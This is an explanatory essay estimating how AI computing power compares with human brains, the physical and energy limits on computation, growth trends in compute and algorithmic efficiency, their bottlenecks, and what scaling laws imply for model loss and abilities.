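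The comparison between all chips and all brains therefore depends on whether it uses memory or operations per second. If each H100-equivalent has about 100 gigabytes of fast memory, the world's chips have the same total memory as 7,000 to 70,000 brains. They perform as many operations per second as 80 million brains.

### Learning from little data

People learn far more than language models do from a small amount of language. A child hears about 100 million words by the age of 13. In 2024 Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). That is roughly 11 trillion words, or about 100,000 times as many as the child hears.

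This ratio is a partly unfair comparison, because Llama 3 learned several languages, programming and a good deal of law and medicine, and no 13-year-old has learned all that. In the BabyLM competition, researchers train models on no more than 100 million words, and the best entries do well on tests of English grammar. They do much worse on tests of basic knowledge of how the world works, which children have in abundance.

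Children also learn from more than words. According to a figure in Carlsmith's notes, each retina sends the brain about 20 million bits a second. Over 13 years of waking life, two eyes would deliver about 1,400 terabytes, more than 20 times the size of Llama 3's training text. But children who are blind from birth also learn to speak fluently, so this visual data can't be essential to learning a language.

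Another possible explanation is that evolution did much of the training in advance. But the human genome holds less than a gigabyte, far too little to specify the strength of every synapse, so people must inherit something closer to a good method of learning than to a store of knowledge. A short method can still be very hard to find, so the genome's small size doesn't mean that engineers will soon find one as good.

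The same pattern appears in games. AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program, played about five million games against itself to master Go. A professional who played ten games a day for twenty years would play 73,000.

### The most that matter can compute

How far hardware could eventually surpass brains depends on physics. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), Seth Lloyd calculated the most that a one-kilogram, one-litre computer could do, whatever its design. He called this computer the "ultimate laptop".

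Its speed depends on its energy. To compute, a system must change from one state to another that is clearly distinguishable from it, and quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for the change, which is shorter for systems with more energy. This leads to the limit

operations per second ≤ 2E / πħ

where E is the energy available and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. Splitting the energy among many processors makes each one slower and leaves the total the same. If the laptop could use all the energy in its mass, given by E = mc², it would perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second.

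In the 1960s, the physicist Hans Bremermann proposed a similar limit of mc²/h, or about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second for each kilogram. Lloyd's figure is exactly four times as high. Lloyd notes that critics faulted Bremermann for misreading the uncertainty principle, and he based his own figure on a later theorem.

Memory has limits of its own. The Bekenstein bound, named after the physicist Jacob Bekenstein, caps the information in any region of space:

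bits ≤ 2πRE / (ħc ln 2)

R is the radius of a sphere around the region and E is the energy inside. For an object with the size and mass of a human brain, the bound is about 3 × 10⁴² bits, at least 10²⁶ times what the synapses appear to store. Only a black hole reaches the bound. Lloyd calculated his laptop's capacity from the number of states that a litre of matter and radiation could actually be in, and got about 10³¹ bits.

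Nobody will build this machine. To use all its memory, it would have to turn its matter into a plasma at about a billion degrees, which Lloyd compared to a thermonuclear explosion. It would also have to get rid of its errors as heat. Even with one error in ten billion operations, a machine the size of a milk carton would have to give off 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun's output.

Lloyd's figure for ordinary matter is more useful: a kilogram could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations a second if each atomic nucleus stored one bit and the natural forces between nuclei and electrons did the computing. These are operations on single bits, and one FLOP may take a thousand of them. Even so, one kilogram would equal 10²² brains if anyone could control every atom and get data in and out. Reading or writing just 10²³ bits at a trillion bits a second would take thousands of years.

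### The cost of erasing a bit

Heat becomes a problem long before speed does. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that destroying information has an unavoidable energy cost. A logic gate called AND takes two bits and outputs 1 only if both are 1. When it outputs 0, the inputs could have been 00, 01 or 10, and the output alone can't show which. Physical laws don't allow that information to vanish, so it ends up in the random motion of nearby molecules, which is heat. The minimum for each bit lost is

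energy = k × T × ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, which links temperature to energy, and T is the absolute temperature of the surroundings. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. An H100 spends roughly a hundred million times as much on each 8-bit operation.

Landauer's principle also helps to set an upper limit on the computing power needed to match a brain. A brain running on 20 watts can erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If each of its basic operations erases at least one bit, and one FLOP is enough to imitate each operation, about 10²² FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain. Both assumptions could be wrong. For example, a brain might in principle do a lot of useful computation while erasing few bits. Carlsmith still thought a higher requirement unlikely, partly because the brain's cells seem to lose far more heat than that kind of computation would allow.

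If each brain needed 10²² operations a second, Kurzweil's 10³⁵ would be only about 1,250 times the computing power of all human brains combined, rather than a billion times.

### The limits of silicon

Today's chips will reach limits of their own well before Landauer's. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how efficient the present kind of silicon chip could become. They added up two costs:

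- Switching transistors. A transistor that works reliably needs perhaps 10 to 100 times the Landauer energy, and a single 4-bit operation switches somewhere between 30 and 3,000 of them.
- Charging wires. Wires haven't improved as transistors have, because the charge that a given length of wire holds barely changes as chips shrink. The voltage can't fall much below 0.1 volts before transistors stop being clearly on or off.

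Current leaking through idle transistors was too small to matter. Ho and colleagues sampled each number at random from its plausible range and got a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. Adjusted for precision, that is about 200 times as efficient as an H100 doing 16-bit arithmetic. The estimate is uncertain by about a factor of five in either direction, so the remaining improvement could be anywhere from 40-fold to 1,000-fold.

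The estimate covers only digital chips that work roughly as today's do. Analogue computing, optical computing and chips that compute inside their memory might do better. If none of them does, the price of computing will eventually depend mainly on the price of electricity. In 2023 an H100 chip cost about $30,000, and the power to run it for five years cost $3,000. Making the chip almost free would cut the total by a factor of only about 11.

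### Powering 10³⁵ operations a second

Kurzweil's "billion times all human intelligence" requires 10³⁵ operations a second, about a trillion times what the world's AI chips can do now. At the Landauer minimum, with one bit erased per operation, the power needed is

10³⁵ × 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules = 3 × 10¹⁴ watts

Humanity's total energy use, including fuel for heating and transport, averages about 2 × 10¹³ watts. Even this ideal computer would use 15 times as much.

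Real arithmetic operations erase more than one bit each. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the most efficient standard circuit for multiplying two 8-bit numbers erases 512 bits. The table repeats the calculation for that circuit, for the best silicon chips that Ho and colleagues think likely, and for chips like those in use now, which perform about 3 × 10¹² 8-bit operations per joule.

| Efficiency | Joules per operation | Watts for 10³⁵ operations a second | Multiple of world energy use |
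|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer minimum, 1 bit erased | 3 × 10⁻²¹ | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 15 |
| Landauer minimum, 512 bits erased | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 1.5 × 10¹⁷ | 7,700 |
| Estimated limit of silicon (8-bit) | 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 9 × 10¹⁹ | 4 million |
| Today's chips (8-bit) | 3 × 10⁻¹³ | 3 × 10²² | 1.7 billion |

The power in the second row is close to that of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and the power in the last row is nearly 200,000 times as much. Hardware resembling today's therefore could not reach Kurzweil's figure on Earth, however cheap the chips become.

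The Landauer limit falls with temperature, so a computer in colder surroundings could use less energy. In deep space, at about 3 degrees above absolute zero, the figure in the first row drops a hundredfold, to less than the world uses today. Refrigerating a computer on Earth doesn't reduce the total, because the refrigerator uses at least as much energy as the computer saves.

### Computing without erasing

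Landauer's minimum applies only to operations that destroy information, and a computer can avoid those. The Toffoli gate, for example, takes three bits and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. Applying it twice restores the original bits, so it loses no information. Any computation can be built from such gates. In 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed that a computer can run an entire computation this way. It saves its intermediate results, copies out the answer, then runs backwards to clear its memory without erasing anything. This takes a modest amount of extra memory and time.

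Reversible computing would therefore remove the 15-fold barrier in principle. The computer would still produce some heat, because it has to erase its errors. If one operation in a billion went wrong and each error required erasing one bit, the erasures for 10³⁵ operations a second would need only 300 kilowatts, about as much as a few hundred homes use.

Physics permits reversible computers, but nobody has a plan for building one at scale. Engineers have built small reversible circuits that give off less heat than ordinary ones, but only when they run slowly. In typical designs, a circuit that runs 100 times slower loses about a hundredth as much energy per operation, so the same total output takes 100 times as many circuits. Michael Frank, a specialist in reversible computing, told an interviewer in 2014 that useful reversible machines would have to be engineered far more precisely than the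 best devices of the time.

### A billion times one brain

Building a billion times the computing power of one human brain is much easier than building a billion times that of all human brains combined. On Carlsmith's central estimate, it would take 10²⁴ FLOP/s, only about 12 times what the world's AI chips can already do. Today's chips would need around 330 gigawatts to reach that, roughly a tenth of the world's electricity. Chips at the estimated efficiency limit of silicon would need less than one gigawatt, the output of a single large nuclear reactor. If 10¹³ FLOP/s is enough for a brain, the world's AI chips already have more computing power than a billion brains.

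Physics allows enormous hardware ratios, but they don't translate directly into ability. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Any modern phone has ample computing power for a network that small. Yet when Carlsmith wrote in 2020, nobody had simulated a worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations.

Ability doesn't shrink in proportion to hardware in people either. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect half of a patient's brain to stop severe seizures. In one study that Carlsmith cites, IQ changed by less than 15 points in 34 of the 53 patients tested before and after surgery. That half was already diseased and may have been contributing little, so the result doesn't show that a healthy person could spare it. But someone who counted only neurons would have expected a far larger loss.

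## How fast computing power and efficiency are growing

AI developers are spending more on chips, chip designers are increasing the computing power each dollar buys, and researchers are finding methods that need less compute for the same result. Forecasters often multiply these three gains into one quantity, called effective compute. If a new training method matches last year's best model with a third of the compute, each chip does as much as three did before, so effective compute triples even if nobody buys more hardware.

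### Ten billion times in ten years

Genewein and colleagues estimated from the trends of the past decade that compute per dollar grows 1.5 times a year, spending on AI hardware 2.5 times and algorithmic efficiency 3 times, though some estimates for algorithmic efficiency are twice as high. Multiplying the three rates gives a yearly growth in effective compute of 11.25 times, which they rounded down to 10. Ten years at that pace would multiply effective compute by 10¹⁰, or ten billion. For every copy of an AI system that people can run today, they could then run more copies than there are human beings.

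Kurzweil's billion compared computers with brains. This ten billion compares the AI industry with itself ten years earlier.

The spending part of the projection is the hardest to believe. If spending grew 2.5 times a year, it would be about 9,500 times larger after a decade. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), investment in AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's economic output. Multiplying that by 9,500 gives roughly 80 times the world's current annual output.

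Better chips and algorithms alone cut the cost of a fixed AI workload fourfold each year, so the fall doesn't depend on growth in spending. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 after six years and just under $1,000 after ten.

Newer figures change the projection in both directions. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, reports that chip performance per dollar is growing 1.49 times a year, almost exactly the rate above, and that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5 times a year. The second figure already includes the improvement in chips, so it can't be compared directly with the similar DeepMind figure for spending. Dividing 2.5 by 1.49 shows that spending is growing only about 1.7 times a year.

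Estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency is improving have gone up. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho guessed that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. His estimate includes gains from better training data as well as better algorithms.

| Component | Rate used by Genewein and colleagues | Growth over ten years at that rate | Newer rate from Epoch AI |
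|---|---|---|---|
| Compute per dollar | 1.5× a year | 58× | 1.49× a year |
| Spending on chips | 2.5× | 9,500× | about 1.7× (implied) |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3× | 59,000× | 10× (2× to 50×) |
| Effective compute | 11.25×, rounded to 10× | 10 billion× after rounding | 25× (5× to 125×) |

The newer total is higher but much less certain. Over ten years, growth of 5 times a year gives a factor of ten million, and growth of 125 times a year gives about 10²¹. Nearly all of that spread comes from the estimate of algorithmic efficiency.

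### A billionfold increase since 2012

AlexNet, a program that learned to label photographs, set off the boom in deep learning when it won an image-recognition contest in 2012. Its training took about 5 × 10¹⁷ floating-point operations (FLOP). Training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the most of any training run for which Epoch AI gives a figure. The compute used in the largest training runs therefore grew about a billionfold in just under 13 years, or about fivefold a year on average.

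A rough calculation shows where the billion came from. AlexNet's developers used two gaming graphics cards for about six days. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy 200,000 H100 chips for about three months if they ran at a third of their top speed, and Epoch AI lists an xAI data centre with that capacity in early 2025. That is 100,000 times as many chips, each about 600 times as fast, working for 15 times as long:

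100,000 × 600 × 15 = 900 million

So five of the nine orders of magnitude came from using more chips, and fewer than three came from making them faster.

Companies rarely publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it from the hardware, the length of the run or the size of the model. Epoch AI grades the estimates in its *AI models* database as accurate to within a factor of 3, 10 or 30. Training compute is growing so fast that a tenfold error moves the date of the billionfold mark by only 17 months. Most figures for 2026 are guesses. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated the training compute of Anthropic's Claude Mythos at around 10²⁷ FLOP, which would be two billion times AlexNet's.

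The time that another billionfold increase would take is 9 divided by the base-10 logarithm of the yearly growth factor.

| Growth per year | Years to grow a billionfold | Date reached, from mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5× (computing power of all AI chips sold) | 22.6 | early 2048 |
| 4× (low estimate for the largest training runs) | 14.9 | mid-2040 |
| 5× (central estimate for the largest training runs) | 12.9 | mid-2038 |
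| 10× (effective compute) | 9 | mid-2034 |

Only the last row includes gains in efficiency. If algorithms have improved threefold a year since AlexNet, they have multiplied the billionfold growth in physical compute by about a million. If both had grown at constant rates, the effective compute of the largest training runs would have passed a billion times AlexNet's by about 2020.

### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

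Researchers have to measure efficiency indirectly, since they can't count it as they count chips. They find two models that perform equally well and calculate how much less compute the newer one needed.

One way to measure efficiency gains is to choose a test score, find the models that reached it in successive years, and see how fast their training compute fell. With few models to compare, the results can be absurd. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. At that monthly rate, efficiency would grow by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year.

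Another method is to fit a statistical model of how performance depends on compute and date. This uses more of the data but needs stronger assumptions. Ho admits that one of his own papers assumed every company had equally good methods at any given moment, and that correcting this could make the estimated growth up to nine times slower. The four main estimates he lists have central values of 3x, 3x, 6x and 16x per year.

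He also finds his own guess of tenfold a year a little hard to believe. At that rate, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet the two have broadly similar designs.

A study by Ho and others implied that language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to explain this gain by training small models and changing one design feature at a time. Most changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. The separate gains multiplied to a factor of 21.7, but a model with all the changes was only 7.9 times as efficient because the improvements partly overlapped. Even when they included estimates from other studies for changes they could not test, the total gain stayed below a factor of 100.

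The researchers found much larger gains when they varied the amount of compute. Before 2017, many language models were LSTMs, networks that read text one word at a time. Current models are transformers, which process all the words in a passage at once. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy target for prediction error, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The fitted trends imply that the transformer's advantage slightly more than doubles with each tenfold increase in compute.

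Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which is on the trend for notable models in 2023 but far below that year's largest runs. They estimated a total gain of 3,360 times since 2012, or 2.1 times a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the transformer and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data.

If they are right, the rate of progress depends on what new models are compared with. Suppose a company trains the same type of model every year with four times as much compute as the year before, without improving the design. The model's efficiency appears to rise by 63% a year relative to an LSTM, because LSTMs fall further behind as compute grows. But it doesn't rise at all relative to an ordinary transformer, because the model is twice as efficient as the transformer at every scale.

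It also becomes wrong to multiply the growth of compute by the growth of efficiency as if they were independent. Some of the efficiency gain is a result of the extra compute and would fade if compute stopped growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) sets out the difference with two formulas, in which C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute:

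C = A × T

C = min(A, T) × T

Suppose A and T are both 100. Doubling the quality of the algorithms doubles capability under the first formula, but changes nothing under the second unless compute also increases. The second formula is a deliberately extreme case, and the paper offers another explanation for the experimental results. Researchers may have developed algorithms that suit large scales because compute was growing. If so, a shortage of compute might lead them to look for a different kind of algorithm.

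A serious weakness of the experiments is that their largest model had only 29 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the extrapolation to 2023 spans a factor of about 100,000 in compute. The experiments also left out improvements in training data.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the effect of data directly. They took one published model design and one public collection of text from each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models using combinations of the two. Training became 12 times as efficient with newer data, but only 3.7 times as efficient with newer designs. With both together, efficiency rose by a factor of 1.57 a year, about half the usual estimate. These too were small models, which benefit most from carefully chosen text. Patel and Han also point out that better designs may have helped mainly by keeping very large training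 runs from breaking down, which a comparison of small models can't detect.

The often-quoted fall in the price of AI, which Epoch AI puts at a factor of 13 a year for a fixed level of performance, is a fall in the cost of using a model. It reflects cheaper chips and competition between sellers as well as efficiency. Much of it may come from distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a large one. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that similar-looking estimates of three or four times a year hide the difference between training and use. Distillation makes existing abilities cheaper to use but does much less to produce new ones, because somebody has to train the large model first.

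### Time, chips and electricity

Genewein and colleagues list several things that could break the trend, including shortages of data, money, energy and chips, research that gets harder as the easy discoveries run out, and a deliberate slowdown after accidents or a public backlash. They leave open how large each effect would be. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that growth could continue until 2030, and that the most likely reasons for an earlier break are a change of mood among investors, tight regulation, or a shortage of chips or energy.

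Longer training runs have contributed to the growth in training compute, but they probably won't for much longer. The length of the largest runs has increased by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Beyond about nine months, it makes more sense to wait and start with better chips and methods, and on current trends the largest runs will reach that length around 2027. If runs stop getting longer, growth in training compute falls from 5 times a year to about 3.6. This is close to the 3.55 times a year that *Slowdown After 2028* calculates for the raw speed of the largest training systems between 2022 and 2026.

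Developers could make up the difference with more chips, but they have already run short once. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer, an AI news publication, that OpenAI had about 500,000 of these chips at the start of 2025, and that a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000 of them. OpenAI also needed chips to serve its users. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies the bottlenecks in 2025 as high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, and advanced packaging, which joins the two, rather than the factories that make the processors.

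The leading companies have increased their computing power faster than the world total by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic and OpenAI had 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start from 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples, they will have about 80% within five years. If the world total instead grows 2.5 times a year, the newer rate, they will reach that share in three years, by the end of 2028. After that, they could grow only as fast as chip production does.

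Epoch AI's 2024 analysis *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimates that the largest feasible training run in 2030 would use about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 400 times as much as Grok 4. Electricity is the constraint most likely to limit growth first, followed by chip production. If training compute grows fivefold each year, the largest runs would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in the spring of 2029, still more than six orders of magnitude short of a billion times Grok 4's compute.

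Larger sites also take longer to build. xAI finished its first Colossus data centre, which draws about 300 megawatts, in 122 days, but Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives one to three years as typical for a very large site. Colossus 2, the largest known site, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, and Meta expects its Hyperion site to have the capacity of 3.7 million by January 2028.

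The world's AI computing draws tens of gigawatts, comparable to the state of New York, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If computing power keeps multiplying by 2.5 each year and chips do a third more work per watt each year, AI's demand for electricity will multiply by about 1.9 each year. Starting from 30 gigawatts, it would equal the world's present electricity supply in a little over seven years.

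Repeating Grok 4's training at a billion times the scale in the same number of weeks, even with chips at the estimated efficiency limit of silicon, would take about 75 times as much power as humanity now uses for everything. Another billionfold increase in effective compute would therefore have to come largely from better algorithms or a new kind of hardware.

### Money

Opinions differ on whether money is already a limit. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) used Anthropic's expansion as a test case and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. The Information, in an article about a panel of executives from three cloud companies, called capital the main bottleneck. It put the cost of a gigawatt of capacity at up to $50 billion and the total needed by 2030 at about $7 trillion. A shortage of capital affects cloud companies sooner than the largest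 technology firms, which have paid for much of their construction from profits. But Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026.

From there, the companies have to borrow, find new investors or earn much more from AI. If investment keeps growing 1.7 times a year from $1 trillion, it will reach a tenth of the world's present output by about 2031. Once the leading companies have absorbed the rest of the market, sustaining their growth of 4 times a year would be even harder, because total investment would have to more than double every year. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. Even if spending stayed flat, companies would still add new chips each year, and each year's chips would be better than the last.

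### Data

Training data doesn't have to grow as fast as compute. The compute for a training run is roughly proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the amount of data, and it is most efficient to increase both by the same factor. So a hundredfold increase in compute calls for ten times as much data, and a billionfold increase for about 32,000 times as much.

Llama 3 trained on about 11 trillion words. Multiplying that by 32,000 gives about 44 million words for every person alive, or more than 400 novels each. Human writing can't supply that much text. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that AI developers will run out of high-quality text later this decade. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a forum post, predicts that the largest models of 2028 will have less than a quarter of the data they need, which would cancel part of the benefit of their extra compute.

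Better selection of training data has helped so far, but most of the collections that Patel and Han compared were drawn from the same archive of the web, and sorting it again can only help so much. Developers can also have models generate training data. Models that train repeatedly on their own unfiltered output tend to stagnate or get worse. The method works better when the results can be tested outside the model, for example by checking whether a program runs or a simulated machine stays upright. In such fields, developers can use extra compute to produce more data. Genewein and colleagues therefore think that a shortage of data may slow progress without stopping it.

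## What a billion-fold increase in compute buys

If effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year, it will multiply by a billion in nine years. Researchers have formulas for how extra compute changes a model's loss, which is its average error in predicting text, but no equally reliable way to predict how it changes the model's abilities.

A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next in a passage. Its loss is the average of −ln p over text outside its training data, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it a 100% chance would have a loss of zero. Researchers find a scaling law by training models of many sizes and fitting a formula to their losses.

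### The power law of 2020

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with anything from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. Loss fell smoothly as compute grew over eight orders of magnitude, along the curve

L = (C₀/C)^0.050

where L is the loss, C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant that depends on the text and on how it is split into tokens. The exponent of 0.050 is very small. Doubling the compute lowers the loss by about 3%, and a billion times the compute divides it by

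(10⁹)^0.050 = 10^0.45 ≈ 2.8

The paper includes a chart of how best to allocate a billionfold increase in compute, and nearly all of it goes to larger models. By the paper's scaling exponents, the model would be 3.7 million times as large but would need only about 270 times as much data.

This law can't hold indefinitely, because it would eventually bring the loss close to zero, and no model can predict text perfectly. Kaplan and colleagues found that two of their own formulas contradicted each other at about 9 × 10²³ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten. They conjectured that language models of this type might reach their best possible performance there. The largest training runs have since used several hundred times as much compute, and models have kept improving. The formulas contradicted each other because they had training data growing too slowly as compute increased.

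### Irreducible loss

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and varied the length of training properly. Kaplan's team had planned every run for the same length and read off results partway through, which made short runs look worse than they needed to be and tilted the advice towards large models. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and data should grow at about the same rate. Their formula is

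L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

and it has three parts:

- E, the irreducible loss, is what a perfect predictor would still get wrong. After the words "She was born in", no amount of intelligence reveals which town comes next. The fitted value is 1.69.
- A/N^0.34 is the extra loss from having a model of limited size. N is the number of parameters, and A is 406.4.
- B/D^0.28 is the extra loss from training for a limited time on limited text. D is the number of training tokens, and B is 410.7.

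The second and third parts together make up the reducible loss. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94.

Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so one can work out what a billion times as much would do:

1. To get the lowest loss for a given amount of compute, N should grow as C^0.45 and D as C^0.55. The new model would be about 12,000 times as large and would train on about 86,000 times as much text, if anyone could find it.
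2. The reducible loss then falls as C^−0.154. Since 10^(9 × 0.154) is about 24, it shrinks 24-fold.
3. For a model that starts at Chinchilla's level, the reducible loss drops from about 0.25 to 0.01. The total drops from 1.94 to 1.70.

The typical probability the model gives the right token (strictly, the geometric mean) rises from 14% to about 18%, and a perfect predictor would do barely any better.

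### How far to trust the formulas

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce this formula. They didn't have the original data, so they recovered 240 of the training runs from a published chart, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot. Their best fit was noticeably different:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Hoffmann and colleagues' fitting program stopped too early, and rounding the exponents for publication made the fit even worse. They also reported margins of error so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. The new formula agrees much better with the 20 tokens per parameter they actually used to train Chinchilla.

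| Effect of a billion times the compute | Model size | Training data | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 3.7 million× | 270× | (no floor in the formula) | down 65% |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 12,000× | 86,000× | down 24-fold | down 12% |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 41,000× | 24,000× | down 40-fold | down 8% |

The last two rows start from a model like Chinchilla. With the refitted formula, the reducible loss falls further but the total loss falls less, because the higher floor leaves less loss to remove. After a billionfold increase in compute, the reducible loss would be 0.01 or less, which is smaller than the standard error of 0.03 that Besiroglu and colleagues give for the floor.

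Researchers are still revising the shape of the law. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that the Chinchilla formula goes wrong when a model is very large for its data or very small for it, because extra parameters and extra data help each other. Their version raises the sum of the two reducible terms to a further power, k:

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

This cut the average error from about 5% to 0.7% on the largest of their own runs, which they had left out of the fit. At the scale of today's largest models, the two formulas give best ratios of data to parameters that differ by a factor of about 100.

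Even with the formula settled, its constants are hard to estimate. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) took four published sets of training runs, searched for alternative fits that matched the data at least as well as the standard method's, and extended the curves to 300 times the largest compute in each set. Depending on the set, equally good fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a given loss. That extrapolation covers only two and a half orders of magnitude, compared with nine for a billionfold increase. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats a scaling law as a local description of experiments rather than a universal theorem, which seems right. The numbers in the table show what the formulas imply, but they are poor forecasts.

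### From loss to skill

None of these figures measures how many times more capable a model becomes. A model with 2.8 times lower loss isn't 2.8 times as capable, and a 12% reduction in loss may improve a model by far more than 12% in the ways that matter to its users.

Chinchilla used the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model that was four times as large but trained on much less text. By Hoffmann's formula, Chinchilla's loss is less than 3% below Gopher's 1.99. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%, though it did worse in four subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic. It scored 82.3% on reading-comprehension questions from high-school exams, compared with 71.6% for Gopher. The gain was smaller on a test of guessing the last word of a passage, from 74.5% to 77.4%.

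By the same formula, a well-balanced model would need nearly four times as much compute to lower its reducible loss by the same amount. A billionfold increase is about fifteen fourfold increases. Fifteen further gains of 7.6 points would take the MMLU score to 182%, so the gains have to shrink, but the formula for loss doesn't show when.

OpenAI's GPT-4 used about 5,000 times as much training compute as GPT-2. For models with those amounts of compute and an ideal balance between model size and training data, Hoffmann's formula gives a drop in loss of only 17%, from about 2.21 to 1.83. Yet GPT-2 struggled to keep a story coherent for a page, while GPT-4 could pass professional exams.

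Loss is an average over all text, so a skill that matters only occasionally barely changes it. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on getting a sum right. A model that learns arithmetic might raise its probability for those tokens from 1% to 90%, and its average loss would fall by ln(90)/10,000, or 0.00045. The last 0.01 of reducible loss could therefore include more than twenty such skills, or it could consist mostly of obscure names and dates, which would make almost no difference to what the model can do.

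Ratios of total loss also depend on how random the test text is. Kaplan and colleagues imagined adding a string of random tokens to every passage, which would raise every model's loss by the same amount. If that amount were 2, a fall from 3 to 1.5 would become a fall from 5 to 3.5, and the ratio would drop from 2 to about 1.4 without any change in the models. Measuring loss from the floor avoids this problem but still measures prediction rather than ability.

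In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish a model's performance, such as its loss, from its capabilities, meaning the problems it can solve. Performance improves continuously, but capabilities can appear abruptly and are harder to predict.

Some of these sudden jumps come from the way researchers score the test. Suppose an answer is 20 tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. A model with an 80% chance of getting each token right, independently of the others, gets the whole answer right about 1% of the time. At 90% per token, that rises to 12%, at 95% to 36%, and at 99% to 82%. The share of correct answers can therefore leap while the share of correct tokens rises steadily.

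This argument makes the jumps less mysterious and gives forecasters a smoother trend to extrapolate. But the jumps still matter. A program that is 95% right usually doesn't run, so strict marking is appropriate for many purposes. The argument also can't rule out real discontinuities. A model that stopped memorising sums and learned a general method of adding would improve quickly by any measure.

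### Reinforcement learning

Everything so far concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now follow it with reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of chip time finding out how the results depend on compute. Their formula is an S-shaped curve:

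R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of test problems the model solves, R₀ is that share before RL, and A is the ceiling R approaches as compute grows without limit. C_mid is the compute needed to reach half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

In an invented example, a model starts at 21% with a ceiling of 61% and a B of 1. At C_mid it solves 41% of the problems. With ten times as much compute it solves 57%, and with a hundred times as much, just under 61%. Raising compute to a billion times C_mid adds less than half a point more.

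The 61% ceiling comes from a real experiment by Khatri and colleagues, who trained a model of 8 billion parameters with the best method they found. They fitted the curve to the first half of a run of 100,000 chip-hours, and the second half followed it closely. Other methods had lower ceilings, and some that looked best at small scale were worse at large scale.

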